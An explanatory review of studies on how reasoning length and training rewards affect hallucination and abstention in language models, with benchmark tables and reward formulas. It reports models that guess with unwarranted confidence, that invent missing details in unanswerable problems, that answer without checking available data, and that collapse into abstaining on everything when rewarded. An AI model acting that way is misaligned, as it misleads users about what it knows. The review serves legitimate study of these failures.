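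The researchers prompted most models to answer only when sure and otherwise to reply "I don't know". GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined over 80% of questions under that instruction, so the researchers dropped it for those two.

Longer reasoning did not consistently improve accuracy for 12 of the 14 models. The exceptions were the two Gemini 2.5 models, whose lowest limits had cut their reasoning short. o4-mini wrote more than eight times as much reasoning with almost no change in accuracy. GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, gained 3–5 points on FRAMES between low and medium effort, but nothing more at high effort.

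Models often gave more wrong answers. On SimpleQA, the share of wrong answers rose by over 15 percentage points for GPT-5-mini, 9 for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b. It fell by 4.4 points for Grok-3 mini, and by over 12 for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a small model fine-tuned on reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 wrote.

To find out why, Zhao and colleagues looked at the questions that a model got wrong at one reasoning level but not at the other. For gpt-oss-20b on SimpleQA, 95.0% of the new errors at high effort were on questions it had declined to answer at low effort, and the other 5% were on questions it had answered correctly. For Grok-3 mini, 93.1% of the errors that disappeared at high effort became abstentions, and the other 6.9% became correct answers. For both models, the change was mostly in which questions they tried to answer.

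How much the extra errors matter depends on the scoring. With longer reasoning, GPT-5's share of wrong answers on SimpleQA rose by 9 points, but its score on a measure that combines accuracy with the share of attempted questions answered correctly stayed at around 52%. This implies it gained at most a few correct answers per hundred questions. Right-or-wrong grading would slightly favour the longer reasoning, while deducting one point per wrong answer would count heavily against it.

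Some of the new errors seem to occur because the model becomes more confident as it reasons, without gaining any evidence. In one example, gpt-oss-20b tried to recall when a researcher received an honour. At low effort it considered a few possibilities and abstained. At high effort it went from "maybe in 2005" to being fairly sure of 2005, which was wrong, citing a CV and a web page it could not open. Zhao and colleagues also report that wrong answers first appear 46% of the way through the reasoning at low effort and 17% at high effort. They interpret this as the model committing to an answer early and then defending it. But the high-effort chains were more than eight times as long on average, so the wrong answer probably came later when counted in words, which makes the percentages weaker evidence for their explanation than the example.

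Extra computation had a different effect when the researchers used it for separate attempts. Taking a majority vote over 15 answers from each of five models lowered the share of wrong answers for all of them, by 8 points for GPT-5-mini and over 15 for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. Accuracy barely changed for most of the models. The drop in errors again came mostly from abstentions, which accounted for 74% of the errors that GPT-5-mini avoided on SimpleQA. A likely reason is that guesses vary between attempts and split the vote, so "I don't know", which is the same answer every time, wins easily.

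In a newer benchmark, by contrast, one model hallucinated less when it reasoned longer. For *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) built some 62,000 names for things that don't exist, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and a conference called "Methods in Intelligent Human", and asked models what each one means, when it began and where. Any details a model supplies are inventions. The two reasoning-model families they tested, gpt-oss-20b and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, invented more than most of the ordinary models. But gpt-oss-20b invented less at medium reasoning effort than at low effort on every type of question. Asked where a made-up term was discovered or took place, it supplied details 73% of the time at low effort and 44% at medium.

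The same model, gpt-oss-20b, made 25 points more errors on SimpleQA with longer reasoning. One difference is that Zhao and colleagues told it to decline unless it was sure, so at low effort it already abstained on many questions and had plenty of room to answer more. Jung and Gonen asked plain questions that assumed the thing existed. At low effort the model mostly accepted that assumption, so more reasoning could do little except make it more cautious. Searching memory for something that doesn't exist may also turn up less to base a guess on than searching for an obscure but real award.

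The size of the improvement may also be overstated. At medium effort and above, gpt-oss-20b often ran out of tokens, and Jung and Gonen counted only completed answers. If this happened more often when the model had difficulty answering, the missing answers may have included many invented meanings. The comparison between reasoning models and ordinary ones is even less controlled, because it compares models from different developers. Gemma 3 12B, which they class as an ordinary model, invented meanings for 87% of the terms, more than any of the reasoning models.

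### Why thinking longer can't supply a missing fact

Zhao and colleagues back up their results with a proof about arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday. Training may have left some information about the right answer in the model, or none. The reasoning comes only from the model, and the final answer comes only from the reasoning, so information can be lost along the way but not gained:

information about the truth in the answer ≤ in the reasoning ≤ in the model

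Mathematicians call this the data-processing inequality. It holds for any amount of thinking and for any number of repeated attempts, as long as nothing enters from outside. A second standard result, Fano's inequality, turns it into an error rate. If there are m equally likely answers and the model holds an amount of information I about which is right, then

chance of not giving the right answer ≥ 1 − (I + log 2) / log m

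For a birthday that never appeared in the training data, I is 0 and m is 365, so the error rate is at least 88%. Reasoning cannot reduce the error rate below this bound. The bound is loose, since the true error rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

The limit counts an abstention as a failure to give the right answer, so it predicts hallucination only when the model answers often. If a model can get at most 12% of unseen birthdays right and answers 90% of the questions, it must get at least 78% of all the questions wrong. Longer reasoning that makes a model answer more often without making it better informed must therefore add errors. Experiments show that longer reasoning makes some models answer more often, but the proof doesn't explain why.

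It is harder to tell how many real questions the limit applies to. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to separate facts a model never stored from facts it stored but can't recall. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and gave each model the original article text up to the point where the fact appears. They counted a fact as stored if the model could complete the statement or answer a question placed there. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer four ordinary questions about it, two of them asked in reverse. For example, a model might correctly answer where Oasis played their first gig but not which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

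By this test, the strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall between a quarter and a third of all the facts without reasoning, but only 11–12% with it. In models designed to reason, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that were stored but not directly known, compared with at most about 20% of those that were not stored.

This fits the proof, since reasoning helped far more where there was something to find. But it also suggests that the proof applies to fewer cases. The best models seldom lack the information for encyclopedia facts, so if their accuracy stays flat as they reason longer, it may mean that they can't recall some stored facts however long they think. The proof's limit should apply more often to facts that hardly anyone wrote down, and to small models. For example, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B gained nothing from reasoning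 on SimpleQA, but gained about nine or ten points on FRAMES, where the individual facts tend to be better known and part of the difficulty is combining them. Calderon and colleagues asked for an answer every time and left the few abstentions out of their scores, so their results don't show whether reasoning makes a model guess more.

Zhao and colleagues accept that reasoning helps when a model has information it isn't using, and they cite the table above as evidence. They also tested the effect of reasoning when a model can get new information, using GPT-5-mini and 200 hard questions that normally require a lot of browsing. When the model had a search tool, more reasoning raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut the share of wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without the tool, nearly 20 times as much reasoning left accuracy unchanged and raised the share of wrong answers by over 10 percentage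 points.

### Before and after reasoning training

None of these experiments isolates the effect of training a model to reason. This training usually rewards a model by grading its answers right or wrong, so the theory predicts that the model will abstain less as training continues.

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested this on four open models of up to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems and told it to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. Every problem had an answer, so that reply never earned a reward. They then gave the models word problems that lacked necessary information. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 30% of these before training and 8% afterwards. The other three models declined 1% or less after training.

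In one test problem, someone erases a number from a run of consecutive whole numbers, and the problem gives the average of the rest but not where the run starts. A model with the standard training assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

The remedy was to replace 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, on which only "I don't know" earned the reward. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then declined 85% of the unanswerable word problems, and two of the other models declined about 80%. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, still declined only 4%. Accuracy on solvable problems fell a little. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's fell from 90% to 85% on school mathematics and from 57% to 50% on competition problems, and stayed at 72% on a broader test.

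This is some of the best evidence that the reward itself affects abstention, because the model, the algorithm and nearly all the data stayed the same. But when a solvable problem was too hard for the model, abstaining still scored zero, the same as a wrong answer, so the training taught models to spot unanswerable problems more than to admit ignorance. A model with the new training also declined 99% of a set of unanswerable factual questions, but the tests of whether it could still answer questions were all in mathematics, so it may have become too ready to decline factual questions in general. The training labels were also imperfect. When two of the researchers reviewed 300 of the unanswerable problems, which o3-mini had written, they found that about 13% were not valid.

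In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on a much wider range of questions and measured how often each abstained when it should. The benchmark draws on 20 datasets with over 35,000 unanswerable questions, including ones with false premises, unknown answers or missing details. One asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't state the dog's weight.

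Abstention was 24% worse on average after reasoning training, and it was worse even in mathematics and science. This average comes from only two pairs of models, not all 20. One pairs Llama 3.3 70B with a version distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and the other pairs Qwen 2.5 32B with a reasoning model called s1.1. Both reasoning models learned by imitating written reasoning, without reinforcement learning of their own, so a right-or-wrong reward can't have acted on them directly. They may have learned from the examples to always reach an answer.

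Tülu 3's developers released a copy of the model after each stage of training, so the effect of reinforcement learning can be measured separately. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the earlier stages, fine-tuning on example answers and then preference tuning, improved abstention on most kinds of question. The last stage, reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers, made it worse. Results for a larger version of the model were consistent with this.

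The reasoning models often expressed uncertainty in their reasoning, then filled in the missing detail and gave a definite answer. Researchers found many more expressions of uncertainty when they examined the reasoning as well as the final answer. This suggests that the models could sometimes detect a problem but that training had given them no incentive to act on it. Letting s1.1 reason for longer made it more accurate on solvable problems, but its abstention on unanswerable ones stayed flat or got worse. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

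### Why the studies disagree

Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, compared six ordinary models with reasoning counterparts and found that the reasoning models hallucinated much more on all three benchmarks. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, found that whether reasoning models hallucinate more depends on how they are trained. Developers' own figures for reasoning models are just as mixed. The table shows how much each reasoning model's accuracy differed from that of an ordinary counterpart, in percentage points, as measured by Yao and colleagues.

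| Recipe | Models | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example reasoning, then reinforcement learning | 4 | +0.6 to +4.7 | +2.2 to +4.0 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 3 | −3.8 to +0.6 | −29.9 to −5.6 |
| Example reasoning only | 5 | −5.0 to +0.1 | −16.0 to +1.7 |

Differences in training recipe explain part of the conflict. Four of the six reasoning models that Li and Ng tested had learned only from examples written by DeepSeek-R1, and Yao and colleagues also found that models of this kind lost accuracy on average. Two of the models appear in both studies. In their survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026) accordingly treat the effect of the full training recipe as the point still in dispute.

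Both studies compared DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1 and got opposite results. In one, R1 was more accurate on SimpleQA (28.5% against 23.8%) and TriviaQA, which both test recall. In Li and Ng's study, R1 hallucinated more on three benchmarks, two of which invite common misconceptions, while the third asks a model to pick the true answer from two candidates. The two sets of benchmarks test different skills, and reasoning can help a model recall a stored fact but can also help it argue for something false. Li and Ng read 200 answers that V3 got right and R1 got wrong, and traced most of the errors to a false step in the reasoning. They didn't examine answers that R1 got right and V3 got wrong, so their analysis shows how reasoning fails but not how often it helps.

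The favourable result for the full recipe is also weaker than it looks. One of its four comparisons is between Qwen3-32B with reasoning switched on and the same model with it switched off, which doesn't test the effect of training. Another compares a reasoning model with a base model that had received no post-training. For the other two, the researchers couldn't get the model that the reasoning training had started from, so they used a related model.

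The largest difference between the studies may be what they count. Yao and colleagues treat lower accuracy as more hallucination, but an abstention lowers accuracy just as much as an error does, so this measure can be misleading. When reasoning was switched on in Qwen3-8B, its accuracy on SimpleQA fell from 3.8% to 3.3%, which counts as slightly more hallucination by that measure, but the share of questions it answered wrongly fell from 77.1% to 30.0%. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the opposite pattern, as its accuracy rose by 10 points but its wrong answers rose by 19. The models trained by reinforcement learning alone also tended to get stuck repeating themselves or to give a final answer that didn't match their reasoning. These failures, rather than false beliefs, may explain some of the 30-point drop that one of these models showed on TriviaQA.

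Li and Ng also give a mathematical account of why a right-or-wrong reward would cause hallucination. Their strongest point is that if a model always gives the same wrong answer to a question, every attempt earns 0, so training has no better attempt to reinforce and doesn't correct the mistake. This explains well why confident errors survive training, but not why they would become more common, because a model that always abstained would also earn 0 every time and wouldn't change either. For errors to become more common, the model has to guess occasionally and sometimes be right, so that the reward favours guessing over abstaining.

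### Models from late 2026

Comparing models with and without reasoning is getting harder because some newer models always reason. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) found no way to switch reasoning off in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and it can't be switched off in Claude Opus 5.5 either. Researchers can still vary how much these models reason.

*SciResearch-Eval* (November 2026) tested models that run experiments and report their estimates as ranges. On 66 tasks, the Claude 5.5 models' ranges improved steeply as they reasoned more, and GPT-6 Astra's also improved. The models didn't simply widen every range. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, did not improve with more reasoning. The tasks involve judging experimental results rather than recalling facts, but giving a range of the right width takes much the same skill as knowing when to abstain. More reasoning may therefore improve recent models'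 self-knowledge more than it improved that of 2025 models.

Results from October are less encouraging. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) tested models on questions about data files that they could open with tools, and recorded how often they answered without opening them. GPT-5.4 often did so with reasoning off, and turning reasoning on fixed this. GPT-5.5 still did so at every setting. At low effort it answered 96% of the questions on one benchmark and 98% on another without using a tool, and high effort reduced these rates only a little. At high effort on the first benchmark, it was right 49% of the time when it looked at the data and 20% when it didn't, although the questions on which it looked may have been easier. Changing the system around GPT-5.5 to require evidence from outside the model did get it to look at the data.

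## Experiments that change the training reward

If right-or-wrong grading teaches models to guess, changing the reward should change how often they abstain, even when the model, data and training method stay the same. Researchers have tested this in several experiments since 2025, mostly on open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. But a new reward can teach a model to abstain on the right questions only if the model's internal state already differs between questions it can and can't answer.

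### Signals inside the model

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for such a signal in ten open models from five families. Before a model writes its first word, it gives every possible word a score. The researchers calculated a margin by subtracting the highest score of any word that would begin an abstention from the highest score of any word that would begin an answer. A positive margin predicts that the model will answer. The sign of the margin matched what the model wrote 97.6% of the time.

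The unanswerable questions in this study either had no definite answer or came with passages that did not contain the answer. When an answerable question was paired with an unanswerable one, the margin was higher for the answerable one about 81% of the time on average, compared with 50% by chance. But the models often answered unanswerable questions anyway, and the margin was positive on 27% of them.

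To find out why, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to each component of a model and trained the gates to find which components affected the margin. A median of about 5% of components affected it. The ones that push the model toward answering were concentrated in earlier layers, while the ones that push it toward abstaining came later and were often too weak to reverse the decision. Moderately amplifying the later group cut wrong decisions to answer by about a third but raised needless abstentions from 32.0% to 41.5%, so it mostly made the models more cautious overall.

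A small classifier that used the activity of these components chose correctly between answering and abstaining 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the models' own margins, and reduced needless abstentions to 12.7%. The models' internal activity therefore contains more information about whether a question is answerable than their responses reflect.

A question about a stranger's birthday is different because it has an answer that the model never learned. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its model Claude 3.5 Haiku had a default "don't know" circuit that familiar names switch off. A familiar name can switch it off even when the model doesn't know the fact in question, and Nguyen and colleagues cite such misfires as a source of hallucinations.

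Reasoning models also seem to detect that some problems are unsolvable but answer them anyway. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave five reasoning models the mathematics problems that Shi and colleagues had made unanswerable, for example by deleting a key fact. They told the models to reply "I don't know" if information was missing, but the models did so on only 17% to 54% of the problems. In the other cases, the models invented the missing detail, such as a $9.99 handling charge, or kept reasoning until they reached the length limit.

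Liu and colleagues interrupted the failed attempts partway through and asked for an immediate answer. More than half of the attempts that had run out of space produced "I don't know" at least once when interrupted. The models could also often explain why the problem was unanswerable, but the request had told them it was, so this is weak evidence that they had recognized it themselves. A simple classifier trained on the models' internal activity gives better evidence. By the end of the reasoning, its accuracy at distinguishing solvable from unsolvable problems was usually over 80%, though it may partly have picked up traces of how the problems were edited.

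They then used this classifier to monitor the model's reasoning and steer it towards abstaining when a problem appeared unanswerable. One 7-billion-parameter model went from abstaining on 21% of unanswerable problems to 74%, while its accuracy on solvable ones fell from 70% to 67%. Its weights did not change, so it already had the ability to spot unanswerable problems.

### A reward with three outcomes

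The most direct change is to stop scoring an abstention like an error. A three-way reward gives

+1 for a correct answer, a for an abstention, −1 for a wrong answer

The confidence threshold is then

t = (1 + a)/2

The threshold is 50% when a = 0, the same as for an error penalty of 1. It rises to 75% when a = 0.5 and falls to 25% when a = −0.5.

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a = 0 in *TruthRL*. They trained two models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, using the group-based method that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. For comparison, they trained the same models with a reward of −1 for any response that wasn't correct, including abstentions. Because the method compares each response with the rest of its group, this is equivalent to a reward of 1 for correct responses and 0 for all others.

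If a group has seven wrong answers and one abstention, the right-or-wrong reward scores all eight responses the same, so the model learns nothing from them. The three-way reward gives the abstention a value of +2.65 and each wrong answer −0.38. With this reward, training favours abstaining whenever the wrong answers in a group outnumber the correct ones, which applies the 50% threshold to the model's own attempts.

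The table shows averages over CRAG and three other question sets that the models had not trained on. The abstention rates and the last column are calculated from the published figures.

| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong among answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no documents, right-or-wrong | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no documents, three-way | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 40% |
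| Llama 3.1 8B, with documents, right-or-wrong | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with documents, three-way | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, no documents, right-or-wrong | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, no documents, three-way | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, with documents, right-or-wrong | 47.9% | 50.1% | 2.0% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, with documents, three-way | 37.6% | 14.6% | 47.8% | 28% |

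The results strongly support the incentive argument. Without documents, Llama abstained on about 15% of questions before training. Training with the right-or-wrong reward reduced that rate to zero, while the three-way reward more than tripled it. Providing documents raised the share of correct answers by 13 to 19 percentage points under either reward, but models trained with the right-or-wrong reward still almost never abstained.

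The improvement over right-or-wrong training came from abstaining. With documents, Llama gave about 29 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions, but also 8 fewer correct ones. If its other answers stayed much the same, it would have been right on roughly a fifth of the questions it newly declined. That is well below the 50% threshold, so it was mostly right to decline. On a set of hard questions that almost none of the trained versions answered correctly, it abstained on 84.5% and answered the rest wrongly, whereas the version trained with right-or-wrong rewards was wrong on nearly all of them.

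*TruthRL* reports in its summary that hallucinations fell from 43.5% to 19.4%, but this compares the trained Llama with the untrained one on CRAG. Training with a right-or-wrong reward alone lowered the rate to 39.5%. Changing the reward therefore accounts for the drop from 39.5% to 19.4%, and it also lowered accuracy from 60.3% to 56.6%.

### How much an abstention should earn

Wei and colleagues also varied a, using Llama on CRAG with documents. As a rose from −0.5 to 0 and then to 0.5, abstentions rose from 15.4% to 24.0% and then to 33.7%, and wrong answers fell from 26.9% to 19.4% and then to 15.8%. Correct answers fell from 57.7% to 56.6% and then to 50.5%.

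They conclude that a reward for abstaining of a = 0 gives the best balance, but they measure balance as correct answers minus wrong ones, which is the score that training with a = 0 rewards. If each wrong answer lost three points instead of one, the model trained with a = 0.5 would come first, with 3.1 points per hundred questions against −1.6 for a = 0. The best reward for abstaining therefore depends on how harmful an error will be in use.

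Small models can react much more abruptly. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained IBM's Granite 3.3 2B and Alibaba's Qwen3 4B on questions from medical entrance exams. They added "I don't know" to each question's four options. The table gives the percentages of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

| Reward for abstaining | Confidence threshold | Granite 2B: correct / wrong / abstained | Qwen3 4B: correct / wrong / abstained |
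|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0.0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0.0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0.0 / 0.0 / 100.0 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

Granite is right about as often as it is wrong, so answering every question gives it an average reward of about zero. In the last row, abstaining on every question guarantees 0.3 per question, and Granite could do better only by choosing very well which questions to answer. Qwen3 4B, which is more accurate, kept answering the questions it was more likely to get right.

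Jha and colleagues did not train a version with a right-or-wrong reward. The closest substitute is the setting in the first row, where even a blind guess among four options breaks even and neither model abstained. Compared with that setting, a reward of 0.3 cut Qwen3 4B's wrong answers by 29 points and its correct answers by about 13.

Most of the settings look worse than the untrained model. When given the "I don't know" option, untrained Qwen3 4B answered 65.4% of questions correctly and 27.3% incorrectly. The version trained with a reward of 0 made about as many errors, but its share of correct answers was nearly ten percentage points lower. The test set had only around 100 questions, so differences of this size could be due to chance.

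Reinforcement learning can also fail because the model never tries abstaining. Before training, Granite abstained on only 0.03% of open-ended mathematics problems, so there were almost no abstentions to reward. After training with a = −0.25, it got 66% right and 34% wrong and never abstained. Jha and colleagues also tried fine-tuning the model first on examples in which they had replaced a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know". After further training with a = −0.5, it abstained on 39% of problems, got 35% right and got 26% wrong. Compared with the model that never abstained, it gave up 31 correct answers per hundred problems to avoid only 8 errors. Because the replaced answers were chosen at random, the examples probably taught the model to abstain without teaching it when to do so.

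### Rewarding abstention only where it belongs

Another approach rewards abstention only on questions that deserve it. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on a mixture in which about 30% of the problems were unanswerable. As in the remedy that Shi and colleagues tested, abstaining on an unanswerable problem earned a reward. It earned 0.3, plus another 0.7 if the model also correctly explained what was missing. On answerable problems the reward was

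+1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong answer, −1 for an abstention

On a hard but answerable problem, this reward favours guessing even more strongly than right-or-wrong grading does, so, like that remedy, it doesn't teach a model to admit ignorance.

The closest thing to a right-or-wrong baseline is a version trained without unanswerable problems. It abstained on only 4.4% of the unanswerable test questions, against 68.1% for the full version, which also gave a correct explanation on 55.1%. On answerable questions, the baseline got 67.5% right and 32.0% wrong, and abstained on 0.5%. The full version got 57.2% right and 22.4% wrong, and abstained on 20.4%. Liang and colleagues describe performance on answerable questions as preserved. The full version did score above the original model's 48.8%, but training on unanswerable problems left it about ten points less accurate than the baseline.

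The penalty for needless abstention was still useful. Without it, the model abstained on 82.4% of the unanswerable questions but also on 36.2% of the answerable ones, and its accuracy fell to 46.1%.

*REIN* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's own attempts to determine when to reward abstention, so no one has to label questions as unanswerable. The model writes 16 responses to each question. If none is correct, an abstention earns 1. If at least one is correct, an abstention loses 1, while a wrong answer gets 0 from this part of the reward. If a model gets a question right one time in ten, 16 attempts will include a correct answer about 81% of the time. The rule therefore discourages abstaining unless the model has almost no chance of being right.

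The model also writes a short judgement of its draft answer before finalising it, and earns a separate reward if that judgement is accurate. Huang and colleagues tested the parts separately with Qwen2.5 7B on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems they also used for training. The wrong-answer and abstention columns are calculated from their figures.

| Training reward | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
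|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong | 84.6% | 15.2% | 0.2% |
| With the abstention rule | 84.3% | 9.2% | 6.5% |
| With the self-judgement reward | 85.2% | 14.8% | 0.0% |
| With both | 85.0% | 8.8% | 6.2% |

The abstention rule removed about 40% of the errors and almost none of the correct answers. With a low threshold, the model declines questions it would nearly always get wrong, so it loses few correct answers. The low threshold also leaves many errors, because the reward still favors answering when the model is right only occasionally.

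The self-judgement reward had little effect on the number of wrong answers. It mainly lowered the "hallucination proxy", *REIN*'s term for how often the model endorses a wrong draft answer. *REIN* reports a 58–72% reduction in hallucination, but that figure refers to the proxy, not to the share of questions answered wrongly.

Huang and colleagues also trained models with their own reproduction of TruthRL's three-way reward. Llama 3.1 8B trained this way abstained on 0.7% of GSM8K problems and got 22% wrong, while the REIN version abstained on 7% and got 10% wrong. The three-way reward had made models abstain often on factual questions, so its effect seems to depend heavily on the subject and the training set-up. On easy mathematics, correct answers outnumber wrong ones in most groups, and in those groups the reward favours answering.

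### Rewarding honest confidence

A reward can also score the model's stated confidence while the model still answers every question. A scoring rule assigns a number to that confidence once the answer is known to be right or wrong. The rule is proper if stating the true probability gives the best possible score on average. One example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the confidence and the result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), where lower is better.

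Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtracted the Brier score from the usual right-or-wrong reward:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here q is the stated confidence from 0 to 1, and c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. If the answer has a probability p of being correct, the average reward is

p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero only when q = p, so the model gets the highest average reward by stating its true chance of being right. For an answer that is right 30% of the time, stating 30% gives an average reward of 0.09, and stating 90% gives −0.27. A model that states its true chance averages p², which grows with p, so it also does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct. Because the gap is squared, stating an intermediate value like 30% can give the highest reward, unlike under the linear correction that Leng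 and colleagues tried.

Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier score alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer with zero confidence, while an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stated with 60% confidence, would lose 0.24 on average. Some other proper scoring rules have the same problem even when combined with the correctness reward. For example, the logarithmic score has no limit on its penalty. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, stated with 50% confidence, would average −0.19 under the combined reward, which is worse than the 0 for an answer the model knows is wrong and gives with zero confidence. Damani and colleagues prove that a rule with a bounded penalty avoids this problem if the reward for correctness is large enough.

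Their reward still encourages guessing, because a guess with a 10% chance of being right, stated with 10% confidence, scores 0.01 on average, slightly above zero. But the model has to state that confidence, and a user or a surrounding program can then discard answers below whatever threshold suits the task. A three-way reward fixes one threshold during training, whereas a reliable confidence figure would work with any threshold.

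Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on questions that each came with eight paragraphs. They had removed none, one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer. In a separate experiment they trained it on mathematics.

| | Right-or-wrong: correct / wrong | Right-or-wrong: calibration error | Confidence-scoring: correct / wrong | Confidence-scoring: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
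| HotpotQA, similar to the training questions | 63.0% / 37.0% | 0.37 | 62.1% / 37.9% | 0.03 |
| Six other question sets | 53.9% / 46.1% | 0.46 | 56.2% / 43.8% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics, after training on mathematics | 72.9% / 27.1% | 0.26 | 72.7% / 27.3% | 0.10 |

The models always answered, so the number of wrong answers barely changed. The new reward instead improved how well the models' confidence matched their accuracy. On the six other question sets, the untrained model had a calibration error of 0.40. Right-or-wrong training increased it to 0.46, while the new reward cut the original error roughly in half.

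The comparison is somewhat unfair because the right-or-wrong model was not trained to state its confidence. Damani and colleagues partly addressed this by giving it the same instructions to analyse its uncertainty. Its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the model trained with the new reward had an error of 0.09 even without the analysis. Most of the improvement therefore came from the training rather than the prompt.

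A model's stated confidence can be well calibrated on average and still be poor at separating correct answers from wrong ones. On HotpotQA, a correct answer had a higher stated confidence than a wrong one in about 69% of comparisons. Discarding low-confidence answers would remove many errors but also a good number of correct answers.

### A search agent with all three parts

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) studied retrieval, reasoning and the training reward together in *To Answer or to Abstain*. Their agent, built on Qwen2.5 7B, searches Wikipedia repeatedly and reasons about what it finds before answering or abstaining. They trained it on 5,000 questions and tested it on three sets of questions that require combining several facts. Some runs started from the standard Qwen model, and in others they first fine-tuned it on 5,000 examples of a stronger model searching and reasoning.

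| Starting point and training reward | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model, right-or-wrong | 47.2% | 52.3% | 0.5% |
| Standard model, right-or-wrong, 30% unanswerable questions | 30.5% | 17.3% | 52.2% |
| Standard model, fixed 0.05 for abstaining | 0.0% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| Standard model, adaptive reward | 45.9% | 29.5% | 24.6% |
| Fine-tuned first, right-or-wrong | 54.4% | 45.4% | 0.2% |
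| Fine-tuned first, right-or-wrong, 30% unanswerable questions | 55.7% | 42.5% | 1.8% |
| Fine-tuned first, fixed 0.2 for abstaining | 48.8% | 27.3% | 23.9% |
| Fine-tuned first, adaptive reward | 52.9% | 27.9% | 19.2% |

When trained with a right-or-wrong reward on only answerable questions, the agent almost never abstained, even though it was wrong about half the time with search and reasoning. Kalai and colleagues predicted this for models with search.

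Adding unanswerable questions to the training data, without changing the reward, had unpredictable effects. The standard model abstained on 52.2% of the test questions, up from 0.5%. Per hundred questions, it gave 35 fewer wrong answers but also nearly 17 fewer correct ones. The fine-tuned model barely changed. It rarely abstained to begin with, so training may have had too few abstentions to reinforce, as with Granite on mathematics.

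A small fixed reward for abstaining was even less stable. The standard model learned to abstain on everything when it received 0.05 for abstaining, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, even though these rewards favor abstaining only when the chance of being right is below 5%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to abstaining being much easier than searching. The training method probably contributed too, because it divides each score by the spread within its group. In a group with no correct answers, a reward of 0.05 for abstaining therefore has the same effect on the model as a reward of 1 would.

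Their adaptive reward sets a different value for each question. First, they measure how often a version of the agent that never abstains gets the question right. Call this p, with a minimum of 0.05. The base reward for abstaining is then

1 − p^γ

where γ is a setting between 0 and 1 that they call the "courage" factor. With γ at 0.2, abstaining earns about 0.45 on a question with a 5% success rate, 0.21 at 30% and 0.02 at 90%. Answering and abstaining earn the same at a success rate of about 25%. With γ at 1, that point is 50%.

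A second step corrects the agent if it abstains too much or too little overall. In each batch of training questions, the average base reward serves as the expected abstention rate. If the agent abstains more often than that, the reward for abstaining falls, reaching −1 if it abstains every time. If it abstains less often, that reward rises, reaching 1 if it never abstains. This prevented the collapse, and the abstention rate settled within 20 to 30 training steps.

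The fairest test of the adaptive reward for the fine-tuned agent is against the fixed reward of 0.2, because both made errors on about 28% of the questions. The adaptive version got four more right per hundred. This advantage disappears at more cautious settings. With an error penalty of 1, the adaptive reward with γ at 1 would score 29.9 points per hundred questions, compared with 29.7 for a fixed reward of 0.6. The recommended setting of 0.2 would score 25.0.

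Zhang and colleagues recommend 0.2 because it did best on their own measure, the average of overall accuracy and accuracy among answered questions. For the fine-tuned agent, this measure rose from 0.556 to 0.585. Differences of a few points need some caution, since two runs that started from the standard model and used a right-or-wrong reward ended up two points apart in accuracy. The clearest benefit is that the agent could learn to search and to abstain at the same time, which neither simpler method did well when starting from the standard model.

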